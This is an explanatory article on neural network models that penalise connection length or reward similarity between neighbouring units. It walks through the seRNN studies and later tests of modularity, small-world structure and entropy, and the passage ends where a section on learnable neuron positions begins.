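# Spatially Embedded Recurrent Networks and Topographic Vision Models

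## What does it mean for an artificial network to have a spatial layout?

Spatially embedded recurrent networks and topographic vision models are artificial neural networks in which every unit, the counterpart of a neuron, has a position in space. In most artificial networks, units have no position. The designer decides which units connect, and each connection has a strength but no length. In a brain, connections are physical fibres that take up space, use energy and delay the signals they carry, and neurons that respond to similar things often lie side by side. The spatial models bring distance into training, either by penalising long connections or by favouring similarity between neighbouring units. Researchers then compare the organisation of the trained networks with that of real brains.

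A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that connection, then adds up the products and turns the sum into an output, its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer sends its activation to every unit in the next. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The designer can add a penalty term to the loss, multiplied by a factor that sets its strength, so that training has to balance accuracy against keeping the penalty low.

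A recurrent network also has connections among units in the same layer, so activity at one moment feeds into activity at the next and the network can hold information over time. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small feature detectors at every place in the image, which is called weight sharing.

### Why an ordinary network has no geometry

Take a network with one hidden layer. Its output for an input $x$ is

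$$y = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant, $\sigma$ is the function that turns the sum into an activation, and $a_j$ holds the outgoing weights. Swap unit 3 with unit 7, taking all their weights along, and the sum contains the same terms in a different order. The output stays the same for every possible input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the argument in this form, and *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) applies it to every hidden layer of a deeper network: the units of a hidden layer have no inherent order. A layer of 100 units has more than $10^{157}$ equivalent orderings.

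Recurrent networks have the same freedom, but *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) points out that the rows and columns of the recurrent weight table must be reordered in the same way, because both list the same units. Convolutional networks are a partial exception. Shuffling the positions inside a feature detector changes what it detects, so these networks inherit the geometry of the image. The order of the detectors is still arbitrary, as *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) notes, so the network doesn't determine whether the detector for vertical edges is next to the one for horizontal edges or far from it.

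For example, a recurrent network might have four units, A, B, C and D, placed one step apart on a line. The A–B and C–D links have weight 1, and the B–C link has weight 0.2. In the order A, B, C, D, every link spans one step, so the sum of weight times distance is 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. In the order A, C, B, D, the two strong links span two steps each and B–C still spans one, so the sum is 2 + 2 + 0.2 = 4.2. Reordering the units changes this sum but not the weights or the function the network computes.

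Someone who only wants a tidy picture can therefore look for the order with the lowest sum after training, without affecting accuracy. When distance is part of the loss, the positions usually stay fixed while training changes the weights. In the order A, C, B, D, taking 0.1 off the weight of A–B lowers the sum by 0.2, whereas taking 0.1 off B–C lowers it by only 0.1, so the penalty is twice as strong on the longer link. Over many steps, nearer units may form strong links and take over the same roles, or the network may lose some of its long links and compute something slightly different.

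### Wiring cost and smoothness loss

The quantity in the example is the simplest wiring cost:

$$\text{wiring cost} = \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The formula uses the absolute value of the weight because a negative weight, by which one unit suppresses another, needs a wire just as a positive one does. Some variants square the distance, and spatially embedded recurrent networks (seRNNs) include a factor for communicability, a measure of how easily signals pass between two units over all routes.

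A smoothness loss penalizes differences between nearby units, without modelling the wiring between them. In *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, Truong and Hasson (2025) built two versions on an 11 by 11 grid of units. The first measures the distance between each unit's incoming weights and those of its immediate neighbours (at most eight), averaged over the grid. The second compares responses, using $1 - r$ for each pair of neighbours, where $r$ is the correlation between their activations over a set of images.

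Both of these losses are local, since they concern only adjacent units. Earlier models often used a global version, which matches similarity to nearness over all pairs and so also makes distant units unlike each other. Truong and Hasson object that clusters in such a model are not a discovery, because any successful training would have produced them. The objection is sound, and a weaker form of it applies to the local losses. They train neighbouring units to be alike, so smoothness alone is unsurprising. But no smoothness loss specifies which features get their own regions, how large those regions grow or which regions border each other.

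Penalizing long connections can produce smoothness. If connections are short, adjacent units receive input from mostly the same nearby sources, so their responses tend to correlate. Conversely, if the units that must exchange signals are those with similar responses, placing them together also shortens the wiring.

A wiring cost does not guarantee that neighbouring units respond alike, nor does a smoothness loss guarantee short wires. If the weight of A–B is changed to −1, A and B suppress each other. The wiring cost is unchanged and still favours keeping them adjacent, but they will seldom be active together, so a smoothness loss on responses would penalise that placement. Conversely, two neighbours on a sheet can have nearly identical weights while each takes input from the whole of the layer below. Their responses are then similar and the smoothness loss is low, although none of the wires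 are short.

Each pressure can also be fully satisfied by a useless network. A network with all weights at zero has no wiring cost, and a sheet of identical units is perfectly smooth. Only the task loss keeps training away from these solutions, and a stronger penalty brings it closer to them. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, place the visual brain between one extreme where every unit detects a different feature and another where all units detect the same one.

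### What the models try to reproduce

Connections in nervous systems are mostly short. In the primate brain, according to Lu and colleagues, connectivity between neurons falls off smoothly with distance along the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) notes that an organism must build and maintain each connection, and that sending signals along it uses energy and takes time. The paper cites several studies suggesting that evolution has minimised the total length of wiring, either by cutting long connections or by positioning neurons so that their connections are shorter. Some long connections remain, and they keep the number of steps between distant regions lower than purely local wiring could.

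Brain networks also form modules, which are clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. They have small-world structure too, meaning that the neighbours of a neuron or region tend to connect to one another, yet any two neurons or regions are only a few steps apart. Watts and Strogatz (1998) introduced the term in *Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks*, using the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* as one of their examples.

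The vision models have different targets. In primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, each neuron responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle. This preferred angle changes smoothly from one neuron to the next, except at points called pinwheels, where all the angles meet, arranged around the centre like the spokes of a wheel. Further along the visual pathway, there are patches of neurons that respond mainly to one category. Lu and colleagues name faces, bodies and scenes, though other authors call scenes "places".

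These maps need an explanation because, by the reordering argument, V1 would compute the same thing, apart from delays, if its neurons were scattered at random over the same area with every connection intact. The need to detect edges explains why neurons with preferred angles exist. Their smooth arrangement must have another cause, and the models test two candidates, wiring length and pressure toward similarity.

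### Modularity and small-worldness

To compare networks with brains on modules, researchers use a score called modularity, $Q$. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, define it for a given division of a network into groups:

$$Q = \sum_i (e_{ii} - a_i^2)$$

where $e_{ii}$ is the share of all links that lie inside group $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of all link ends that belong to group $i$. The term $a_i^2$ is the share one would expect inside the group if the same link ends met at random. $Q$ is therefore the surplus over chance. Mark Newman, a physicist, explains the reason for this correction in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006): a count of links between groups is useless by itself, because putting every node in one group brings the count to zero.

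For links of unequal strength, weights replace counts. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) writes the weighted score as

$$Q = \frac{1}{2W}\sum_{i,j}\left(w_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2W}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

with $W$ the total weight of all links, $k_i$ the summed weight of the links at node $i$, and $\delta$ equal to 1 when two nodes share a group and 0 otherwise.

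In the four-unit example, if A and B form one group and C and D the other, links inside the groups carry 2 of the total weight of 2.2, or 0.91. Each group has half of the link ends, so the fraction expected by chance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and $Q$ is 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41. Raising the weight of B–C from 0.2 to 1 lowers $Q$ to 0.17. Deleting B–C raises it to 0.5, the maximum for two groups of equal size. For $k$ equal groups, *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* gives the maximum as $1 - 1/k$.

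The calculation of $Q$ does not use the units' positions. Changing their order from A, B, C, D to A, C, B, D nearly doubles the wiring cost but leaves $Q$ at 0.41. So if a network trained with a wiring cost has a higher $Q$ than one trained without it, the penalty must have changed the connections.

The score $Q$ has no absolute scale, so a value is most informative when compared with that of a control network of the same size and density. Newman and Girvan found that values of about 0.3 to 0.7 were typical for networks with strong communities, but they also warned that their methods always return some division, even of a random network. Researchers usually report the best division they can find, which slightly inflates every network's score.

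Small-worldness depends on two measurements. The clustering coefficient $C$ is the share of a node's neighbours that also connect to one another, averaged over the network. The path length $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. In a ring where each node is joined to the two nearest on either side, a node has four neighbours, which form six pairs. Three of those pairs are connected, so $C$ is 0.5. If the ring is large, $L$ is high because going round it takes many steps. An illustrated version of the paper by Watts and Strogatz shows that one shortcut across such a ring lowers $C$ only to 0.48 but brings whole neighbourhoods on the far side much closer.

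Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network 'Small-World-Ness'*, combined the two measurements into one number by comparing each with its value in a random network that has as many nodes and links:

$$S = \frac{C / C_{\text{rand}}}{L / L_{\text{rand}}}$$

They call a network a small world if $S$ is above 1. On their main measure, the worm's nervous system scores 3.21 and the macaque cortex scores 1.53. For the human cortex, *Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain* reports a study of brain scans from 124 healthy people. Clustering was 2.36 times the random value and path length was 1.15 times the random value, which gives an $S$ of about 2. The study counted two regions as connected when their thickness varied together from person to person, which is indirect evidence of a fibre between them.

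$S > 1$ is easy to satisfy, even for a network with long paths. A ring of 1,000 nodes with four neighbours each and no shortcuts has a path length of about 125 steps, 25 times that of a random network. But its clustering is 125 times the random value, so $S$ is near 5, higher than the worm's. $S$ also rises with network size, and Humphries and Gurney found it almost proportional to the number of nodes across 27 real networks. It falls toward 1 as a network becomes dense, because a dense random network also has high clustering and short paths.

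Density is a serious problem when measuring small-worldness in artificial networks, because almost every pair of units in a layer has some weight, however small. The usual calculation of $S$ requires discarding the weak links first, and the choice of cut-off affects the result. In *Small-World Propensity and Weighted Brain Networks*, Muldoon, Bridgeford and Bassett (2016) criticised the common measures for depending on density and ignoring the strength of connections, and proposed a replacement. A small-worldness above 1 in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network resembles a brain, unless the clustering and path length used to calculate it are also known.

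### Early models

The field's work on smoothness goes back to the self-organizing map, which the computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen described in the early 1980s. Its units are arranged on a grid, and each has one weight for every input value. For each input, the algorithm finds the unit whose weights match it best, then moves the weights of that unit and its neighbours on the grid a little toward the input. The neighbourhood shrinks as training goes on. Eventually, similar inputs activate nearby units, so the grid becomes a map of the data. The method does not train the units to perform a task or shorten the connections between them. Truong and Hasson note that researchers have recently used it mainly to lay out the features of already trained vision networks.

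In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* (1992), Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan considered whether the specialization of regions in the adult brain might arise through learning, since evidence from newborns had raised doubts that it is present from birth. They trained small, fully connected networks with a penalty on each weight proportional to the distance it spanned. Truong and Hasson report that adjacent units came to have similar tuning and the networks became sparser, which makes this an early case of a wiring cost producing the effects of a smoothness loss. The networks also became more modular, but this result may not be general, since Clune and colleagues report that a later study with other learning algorithms did not reproduce it.

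Clune and colleagues used simulated evolution instead of learning. Their networks received an eight-pixel image, the "retina", and had to determine whether its left and right halves both contained a pattern of interest, a task that splits into two parts. They ran two treatments 50 times each, with a population of 1,000 networks going through 25,000 generations of mutation and selection in each run. One treatment selected only for correct answers. The other also favoured a low connection cost, defined as the summed squared length of all connections, with the hidden units placed wherever they made that sum smallest. With this placement, the cost depends only on which connections a network has, which removes the arbitrariness of the A, C, B, D order.

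The median $Q$ was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The best division of the network put the left and right inputs in separate modules in 56 per cent of the runs with the cost, and in none of the runs without it. The cost did not reduce performance. The median network evolved with it answered correctly for all 256 possible images, compared with 98 per cent of them for the median network evolved without it. When the task changed to deciding whether either half contained a pattern, networks evolved with the cost took a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others. A follow-up paper, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that a connection cost also led to hierarchy, meaning modules nested within modules.

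These networks were tiny, with at most 14 hidden units, and a problem that divides in two favors a network that also divides in two. Modularity also rose on a task that needed all eight pixels at once, though to a lower level. To explain this pattern, Clune and colleagues searched for good networks at every combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect solutions throughout this range, including non-modular ones, so selecting only for correct answers does not favor modularity. The lowest-cost perfect solutions, however, were modular.

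They also tried a cost that counted connections regardless of length, and so did not depend on the units' positions. It raised modularity in much the same way. Modules in a network trained with a wiring cost may therefore result entirely from the pressure to use fewer connections. Testing whether distance also matters requires a control network whose penalty ignores length.

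## What happens when a recurrent network must pay for its wiring?

*Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, November 2023) compared recurrent networks trained with and without a penalty on distance. In the control networks, the penalty depended only on each connection's strength, while in the spatially embedded networks (seRNNs) it also depended on the connection's length and on communicability.

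The study came from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, whose announcement describes the network as a very simplified model of the brain. According to the announcement, the trade-off between the resources that connections require and the need to process information may help explain why many brains have developed similar forms of organisation. Achterberg argues that brains solve hard problems on very little energy, so considering problem-solving and energy use together should help explain why brains look as they do.

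### Building the penalty

The controls use the simplest penalty, the sum of the absolute weights:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the network's errors and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. This penalty pulls on a small weight as hard as on a large one, so training pushes many weights to or near zero, and the network becomes sparse. The units' positions have no effect.

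Multiplying each weight by the distance between its two units gives the wiring cost from the previous section, $\sum |w_{ij}|\,d_{ij}$. A seRNN then multiplies each term by the communicability $C_{ij}$ of the same two units:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\, d_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

Communicability takes in every route a signal could follow between two units, including roundabout ones that pass through the same unit twice. *Genetic influences on hub connectivity of the human connectome* gives a reason for using it on brains: the paper argues that signals in a brain probably do not travel only along the shortest paths, as many other network measures assume. The version in seRNNs comes from Crofts and Higham (2009), in *A weighted communicability measure applied to complex brain networks*, who developed it for networks reconstructed from brain scans:

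$$C = e^{\,S^{-1/2}\, W\, S^{-1/2}}$$

$W$ is the table of weights, and $S$ is a table with each unit $i$'s strength $s_i$, the sum of its weights, on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If some weights are negative, the formula needs their absolute values, since a unit's strength could otherwise be negative and have no real square root. Multiplying by $S^{-1/2}$ on both sides divides each weight $w_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{s_i s_j}$. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) explain that this step limits the influence of unusually large weights in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, a follow-up from the same group.

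If $M$ is the table after this division, the exponential is the sum

$$e^M = I + M + \frac{M^2}{2!} + \frac{M^3}{3!} + \dots$$

where $I$ is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entries of $M$ describe direct links, those of $M^2$ routes of two steps, those of $M^3$ routes of three steps, and so on. The factorials make longer routes count for less.

For example, in a chain of three units, A–B–C, with both weights equal to 1, A and C each have strength 1 and B has strength 2. After the division, each link has the value $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707. Between A and B, the direct link contributes 0.707, three-step routes such as A–B–C–B contribute 0.118, and longer routes add 0.006, for a total communicability of about 0.83. A and C have no direct link, but the route through B contributes 0.25 and longer routes add about 0.02, so their communicability is about 0.27.

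Doubling every weight also doubles every unit's strength, so communicability doesn't change. It depends on how a unit's strength is divided among its links, while the factor $|w_{ij}|$ pushes all the weights to be smaller.

### What the communicability term penalises

The pair A–C adds nothing to the penalty in this chain, because the weight between them is zero, which makes the product zero. Their communicability matters only once training starts to build a link between them. Suppose A, B and C lie one step apart on a line, so a link between A and C would span two steps. The table shows how fast each penalty grows as training adds weight to a link, with $\gamma$ set to 1 and communicability held at its current values.

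| Link that gains weight | Weight only (L1) | Weight × distance | Weight × distance × communicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B (existing, one step) | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| A–C (new, two steps) | 1 | 2 | 0.54 |

The wiring penalty alone penalizes the long link (A–C) twice as much as the short one (A–B). With communicability included, the long link has the smaller penalty. The difference grows if communicability can change as the new link forms, because the rate for A–B stays at 0.83 while the rate for A–C drops to about 0.28.

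The extra factor therefore increases the penalty on links between units that already communicate well, which discourages redundant routes. It is also high for a link that makes up most of the strength of its two units, so the penalty discourages concentrating a unit's strength in a single link. Two units linked only to each other have a communicability of 1.18, compared with 0.83 for A and B in the chain and 0.70 for each pair in a triangle with three equal links.

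This does not quite match the reasons the group gives. Sheeran and colleagues argue that communicability approximates communication in nervous systems better than connectivity alone. That is a reason to measure communicability, but it leaves open whether it should be penalised or rewarded. They also describe distance and communicability as the spatial and topological distance between neurons. But communicability is high when two units are close together in the network, so it is the opposite of a distance. Multiplying by both $d_{ij}$ and $C_{ij}$ therefore penalises links most when the units are far apart in space and close together in the network.

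The product is still defensible as a model of economy, since a second route between two units uses material and may add little. It could also preserve some long connections that a penalty on wiring alone would remove, which might contribute to small-world structure. In either case, only the task loss favors good communication.

### The task and the networks

The networks had to remember a goal and then choose a direction. According to Sheeran and colleagues, who used the same task, the input first marks a goal in one of the four corners of a 3 by 3 grid for 20 time steps. The goal disappears for 10 steps, and then the input shows two possible moves for 20 steps. The network must choose the move that leads closer to the goal. For example, if the goal was at the top right and the options are left and right, the correct move is right. Random noise on the inputs makes each trial slightly different.

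Chance is 25 per cent because the network chooses among four directions, but 50 per cent is a more useful baseline. A network that used the two options but retained no information about the goal would be correct half the time. So would a network that retained the goal but did not use the options, since two directions lead toward each corner and only one of them is on offer. Accuracy well above 50 per cent therefore requires both pieces of information.

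Each network had one recurrent layer of 100 units on an evenly spaced 5 by 5 by 4 grid. If neighbours are one step apart, the longest possible connection spans 6.4 steps. Only 235 of the 4,950 pairs of units are immediate neighbours, so a network that uses only the shortest links leaves about 95 per cent of pairs unconnected.

Every unit received the input directly, and the output layer read from every unit. The penalty applied only to the recurrent weights. So no part of the grid was closer to the input or the output than any other, and the designers did not decide in advance where the network should store the goal.

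Achterberg and colleagues trained 1,000 seRNNs and 1,000 controls, raising the penalty strength gradually from one network to the next within each group. They analysed only the networks that reached more than 90 per cent accuracy, which left 392 seRNNs and 473 controls.

### Modules and small-world structure

The seRNNs were more modular than the controls, with a Cohen's $d$ of 1.07. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The seRNNs also had higher small-worldness, but the difference was smaller ($d = 0.59$).

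The seRNNs and controls overlap widely on both measures. If the values follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen seRNN is more modular than a randomly chosen control about 78 per cent of the time, and about 14 per cent of controls are more modular than the average seRNN. For small-worldness, the seRNN has the higher value only about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With several hundred networks in each group, even much smaller differences would be statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative than the p-values.

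An L1 penalty can therefore produce modular networks too, much as a penalty that ignored connection length did for Clune and colleagues, but networks trained with the spatial penalty tend to be more modular.

A network with only short links tends to be modular even if it has never learned anything. Suppose each unit on the 5 by 5 by 4 grid is joined only to its immediate neighbours, with equal weights. Cutting the grid into eight blocks leaves 170 of the 235 links inside a block and gives a $Q$ of about 0.59, well within the range that Newman and Girvan found for real networks with strong communities. So when a penalty shortens connections, some increase in $Q$ follows from geometry, and the modules need not correspond to different parts of the task.

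Small-worldness follows less automatically because it also requires short paths, and a network with only local links has long paths. This may be why the seRNNs have a smaller advantage on this measure. The result is also harder to interpret because the score depends on network density.

### Where the information goes

Achterberg and colleagues also found that units carrying information about the goal lay close together on the grid, while information about the options was spread across the network. The penalty doesn't specify either arrangement, but it makes the units' positions matter during training.

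Information about the goal may cluster because the input no longer shows the goal during the delay, so the recurrent layer has to keep it in memory by passing signals among its units. The wiring penalty is smaller when units that often exchange signals are close together. The options stay in the input until the network answers, and every unit receives them directly, so the network needs no recurrent connections to distribute them. If this explanation is right, the clustering depends on which information has to be held in memory, and a task that removed the options before the answer might produce clusters for them as well.

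The controls are a weak comparison here because their units' positions play no part in training. By the reordering argument, any cluster in them would be an accident of how the units were numbered. The greater clustering in seRNNs shows that the distance term affects where functions are located, but almost any effective distance term should do that to some degree.

The result on mixed selectivity is harder to predict from the penalty. A unit has mixed selectivity when it responds to several task variables at once, in this case the goal and the options. Neuroscientists often find such neurons in brain areas involved in complex tasks. The researchers measured mixed selectivity across a whole network by correlating the units' sensitivity to the goal with their sensitivity to the options. A strongly negative correlation means that the units divide into specialists for one or the other. A correlation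 near zero means that a unit's sensitivity to the goal does not predict its sensitivity to the options.

The median correlation between the two sensitivities was −0.057 in the seRNNs and −0.303 in the controls. The sensitivities were therefore nearly independent in the seRNNs, while units in the controls tended to specialise. Even the controls were far from cleanly divided into specialists, since a correlation of −0.303 means that one sensitivity accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in the other.

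The more modular networks had less specialised units, which may seem odd but fits the spatial findings. If goal information is concentrated in one region and option information is spread evenly over the grid, units in the goal region will be about as sensitive to the options as units anywhere else, so the correlation between goal and option sensitivity will be near zero. The two results would then reflect the same arrangement, and should not count as independent evidence that the networks resemble the brain.

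A near-zero correlation also doesn't show how a unit combines its two inputs. Under a stricter definition of mixed selectivity, a neuron's response to one variable depends on the value of the other, so its joint response differs from the sum of its separate responses. Units that only add the two signals would have the same correlation.

The seRNNs also used less activation energy. This measure is based on the size of the units' activations during the task and stands in for the energy neurons would use for signalling. The penalty acts only on weights, so training did not explicitly aim to lower activity, but this is a plausible side effect because smaller recurrent weights pass on weaker signals. The spatial layout itself would be responsible only if seRNNs still used less energy than controls with the same total recurrent weight.

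### The window of penalty strength

These features appeared together only within a limited range of penalty strengths. When $\gamma$ is too low, the task loss dominates and training does little to shorten or remove connections. When it is too high, the network loses connections needed to store the goal or combine it with the options, and accuracy falls. In between, the networks solve the task while showing modularity, small-world structure, mixed selectivity and low activation energy. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) also reports a favourable range in a later test, with an optimum that depends on network size.

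Achterberg and colleagues consider this coincidence important. Neuroscientists usually study the structural and functional features with different methods and in different research communities. If all of these features appear when a network must perform a task while limiting its wiring, one explanation might account for them all.

The window partly supports that idea by showing that one setting can produce all the features at once. This was not guaranteed, because the setting that gives the best modules might have ruined accuracy or left the units highly specialised. However, changing $\gamma$ alters the total weight, the sparsity and the length of connections simultaneously, so features that respond to any of these will change together even if they are otherwise unrelated. To show that modules cause mixed selectivity, for example, researchers would have to change the modules while keeping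 the penalty and the total weight fixed.

The location of the window depends on the units of distance, the size of the task loss and the definition of communicability, so it does not measure anything in the brain either. There is no independent biological value of $\gamma$ to check it against. A model that resembles a brain only at certain settings can show that a trade-off is sufficient to produce the resemblance, but researchers still have to choose the setting.

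### Does distance cause the brain-like features?

The L1 controls matched the seRNNs in number of units, task and training, and were also penalised for large weights. Neither learning the task nor a general preference for small weights is therefore enough to explain the average difference between the groups. Networks with no penalty would have been a weaker control, because they would probably look dense and disorganised next to networks with any penalty.

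seRNNs differ from the controls in two ways, because their penalty includes both distance and communicability. The main comparison therefore doesn't show which factor raised modularity, or whether both were needed. Testing this requires networks trained with each factor alone, which Sheeran and colleagues later included.

A penalty that follows a geometry also differs from one that merely varies from link to link. In space, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be very far from C, so a group of units can have lightly penalized connections among all its members. A control for this property would keep the full list of distances but assign them to pairs of units at random. Some links would still be more heavily penalized than others, but the lightly penalized ones would no longer form neighbourhoods. If modularity rose just as much in these networks, three-dimensional space could not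 be the reason. Merely exchanging the positions of whole units would not test this, because the units are interchangeable before training and the geometry would stay the same.

The two groups are hard to match on penalty strength. In a network of 100 units with equal weights everywhere, the communicability between any two units is only about 0.017. The average distance on the grid is about 3 steps, so at the start of training the penalty on a typical weight is multiplied by roughly 0.05 in such a seRNN, compared with 1 in a control. The same $\gamma$ therefore penalizes the two networks very differently. As training removes links, the remaining ones make up a larger share of their units' strength and their communicability rises, so the relation between the two penalties also changes.

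For this reason, it makes sense to compare networks by what they achieve instead of by their value of $\gamma$, and the accuracy threshold is one way to do this. It prevents a network from counting as brain-like merely because a heavy penalty has reduced it to a few local links that no longer solve the task. But the threshold also creates problems.

About six in ten seRNNs and just over half of the controls failed to reach it. The difference in success rates, 8.1 percentage points, is too large to be due to random starting weights. The spatial penalty may make the task harder to learn, or the range of $\gamma$ chosen for the seRNNs may have extended further into the region where networks fail. Adding more networks with weak penalties would have raised either success rate, so we can't use these rates to measure how much a spatial layout hinders learning.

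The selection can affect the structural comparison too. Strongly penalised networks that still pass 90 per cent may be the ones that happened to reach an unusually efficient arrangement, and the averages exclude the failures, which might have had other structures. The remaining seRNNs and controls can also have different mixtures of weak and strong penalties. If the seRNNs were sparser on average, some of the difference in $Q$ would come from sparsity, because a network with fewer links is usually easier to divide into groups. The cleanest comparison would pair each seRNN with a control of the same accuracy and density, and would also report the structure of the failed networks.

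A spatial effect remains plausible because distance was part of the penalty, short links favour modules for geometric reasons, and the modularity effect is large. But it is doubtful whether this effect shows that the same trade-off explains how real brains are organised. Brains also grow before they learn, have delays that depend on the length of their fibres, and receive input from different senses at different places. The experiment shows that brain-like features can arise without these properties, but not that the features arise in brains for the same reason.

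The task's simplicity further limits the conclusion. With four goals, and two options of which exactly one leads closer to the goal, there are only 16 different trials, ignoring noise. A network can solve them all by giving each direction one point if it leads toward the remembered goal and another if it is among the options, then choosing the direction with two points. It only has to remember which of four corners is the goal, and it has 100 units to do so.

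This task is easy enough to have many different solutions, so it is useful for observing which ones a penalty favours. But it can't show whether the features help with anything difficult. Mixed selectivity is valuable in theory because it lets a later stage read out complicated combinations of variables, whereas this task can be solved by adding two scores. Modules might help a network keep several problems apart, but these networks have only one to solve. Training 1,000 networks on this one task makes the averages precise but provides no evidence about other tasks.

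## Do the recurrent results hold for other tasks, sizes and real brain geometry?

The 2023 experiment used one task, one network size and an artificial grid. Later studies changed all three, and several also changed the penalty. Some penalise distance alone, and one rewards a match between weights and nearness without penalising length, so similar results do not always confirm the same claim.

### Modules with low entropy

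Sheeran and colleagues trained networks of 100 units with four penalties: on weight alone (L1), on weight times distance, on weight times communicability, and on the product of weight, distance and communicability. They used the original task and a harder one, recognising spoken digits. For the digits they used spiking units, which send brief pulses as biological neurons do. A model of the inner ear converted recordings of the numbers zero to nine into pulses, and the network had to sort them into 20 classes, one for each number in English and in German.

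The seRNNs were more modular than the L1 controls on both tasks, so the effect does not depend on the original task or one type of unit. The spiking networks were far from expert, though. The analysis included those with accuracy above 45 per cent, where chance is 5 per cent.

The main new finding concerns how evenly a unit's weight is spread over its connections, which entropy measures. Dividing each of a unit's weights by their sum gives shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and the unit's entropy is

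$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A unit with four equally weighted connections has an entropy of 2 bits. If the connections' shares of the total weight are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.36 bits. If one connection has all the weight, the entropy is zero. A network's score is in effect the average over its units.

Entropy can differ between networks that have the same modularity, $Q$. Suppose eight units form two groups of four, with no links between the groups. If each unit has equal links to the other three in its group, its entropy is 1.58 bits. If each group forms a ring instead, each unit has two equal links and an entropy of 1 bit. $Q$ is 0.5 in both networks.

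Among the seRNNs, the more modular networks had lower entropy, but modular L1 networks had high entropy. Sheeran and colleagues conclude that an L1 penalty allows many kinds of modular network, and that seRNNs occupy only a small part of that range. Geometry can explain this, because a unit inside the grid has only six nearest neighbours. If it connects equally to those six and to no others, its entropy is 2.6 bits, compared with 6.6 bits if it connects equally to all 99 other units.

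Distance explains only part of how weight is distributed among connections, however. The correlation between a connection's length and its share of the weight was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end, when length accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. Networks with the distance penalty alone had the lowest entropy of the four groups, so communicability is not needed to concentrate the weights. It seems to make them less concentrated, which is consistent with the communicability factor discouraging connections that make up most of a unit's strength. Because the comparison concerns entropy, it does not show which factor raises modularity.

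The seRNNs also differed in how their activity could change over time. The eigenvalues of the weight table describe whether patterns of activity grow, fade or oscillate, and those with an imaginary part correspond to oscillation. As the penalty became stronger, the seRNNs' eigenvalues lost their imaginary parts. Sheeran and colleagues attribute this to the distance between two units being the same in both directions, which makes the weights in the two directions more alike. A symmetric table has only real eigenvalues. But an L1 penalty also treats both directions equally. The more likely difference is that short connections in seRNNs tend to survive in both directions, whereas in an L1 network, whether a connection survives in one direction has no such link to whether it survives in the other.

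### Larger and smaller networks

In *Paying the price for reach*, Bilal Aslan and Geoff Nitschke, who were not part of the original group, tested the full seRNN penalty on a simplified foraging task with networks of 50, 100 and 200 units. The network received one of four seasons as input for 20 time steps, no input for 10 steps, and one of six food colours for 20 steps, and then had to output "eat" or "don't eat". Yellow food is safe in every season, black food is never safe, and each of the other four colours is safe in only one season. They trained 20 networks for each combination of size and penalty strength, with strengths from 0.01 to 0.25.

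Networks of all three sizes reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy at their best setting. Aslan and Nitschke identify a useful range of penalty strengths from 0.05 to 0.10, where accuracy remained high while the networks became sparser and their connections shorter. Above that range, accuracy fell most sharply in the 200-unit networks, to 88.3 per cent at 0.16, before recovering to 91.3 per cent at 0.25. They suggest that large networks rely more on specific long connections, which the penalty affects most.

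The evidence that larger networks do best with weaker penalties is weak. Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between network sizes at any penalty strength. The penalty strength that gave the highest accuracy was 0.03 for 50 units, 0.05 for 100 and 0.01 for 200, so it did not fall steadily as networks grew.

The task also makes the accuracies look better than they are. A network that ignores the season and eats only yellow food is correct for 20 of the 24 combinations of season and colour, or 83.3 per cent if all are equally common. The remaining 16.7 points require memory of the season, and the average 200-unit network at its lowest point gained less than a third of them. A strong penalty may therefore have severely damaged memory while accuracy stayed close to 90 per cent.

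Modularity rose with penalty strength in the two larger network sizes, but $Q$ reached only about 0.15 to 0.18. In the smallest networks, $Q$ started at about 0.26 and fell before rising again. Small-worldness was above 1 throughout and generally rose with the penalty. Since the study had no control penalty that ignored length, these trends could partly reflect pressure to reduce total connection weight.

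### When units can move

The units in all these networks had fixed positions. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained the positions along with the weights. Danyal Akarca, a lead author of the 2023 study, was also on this team.

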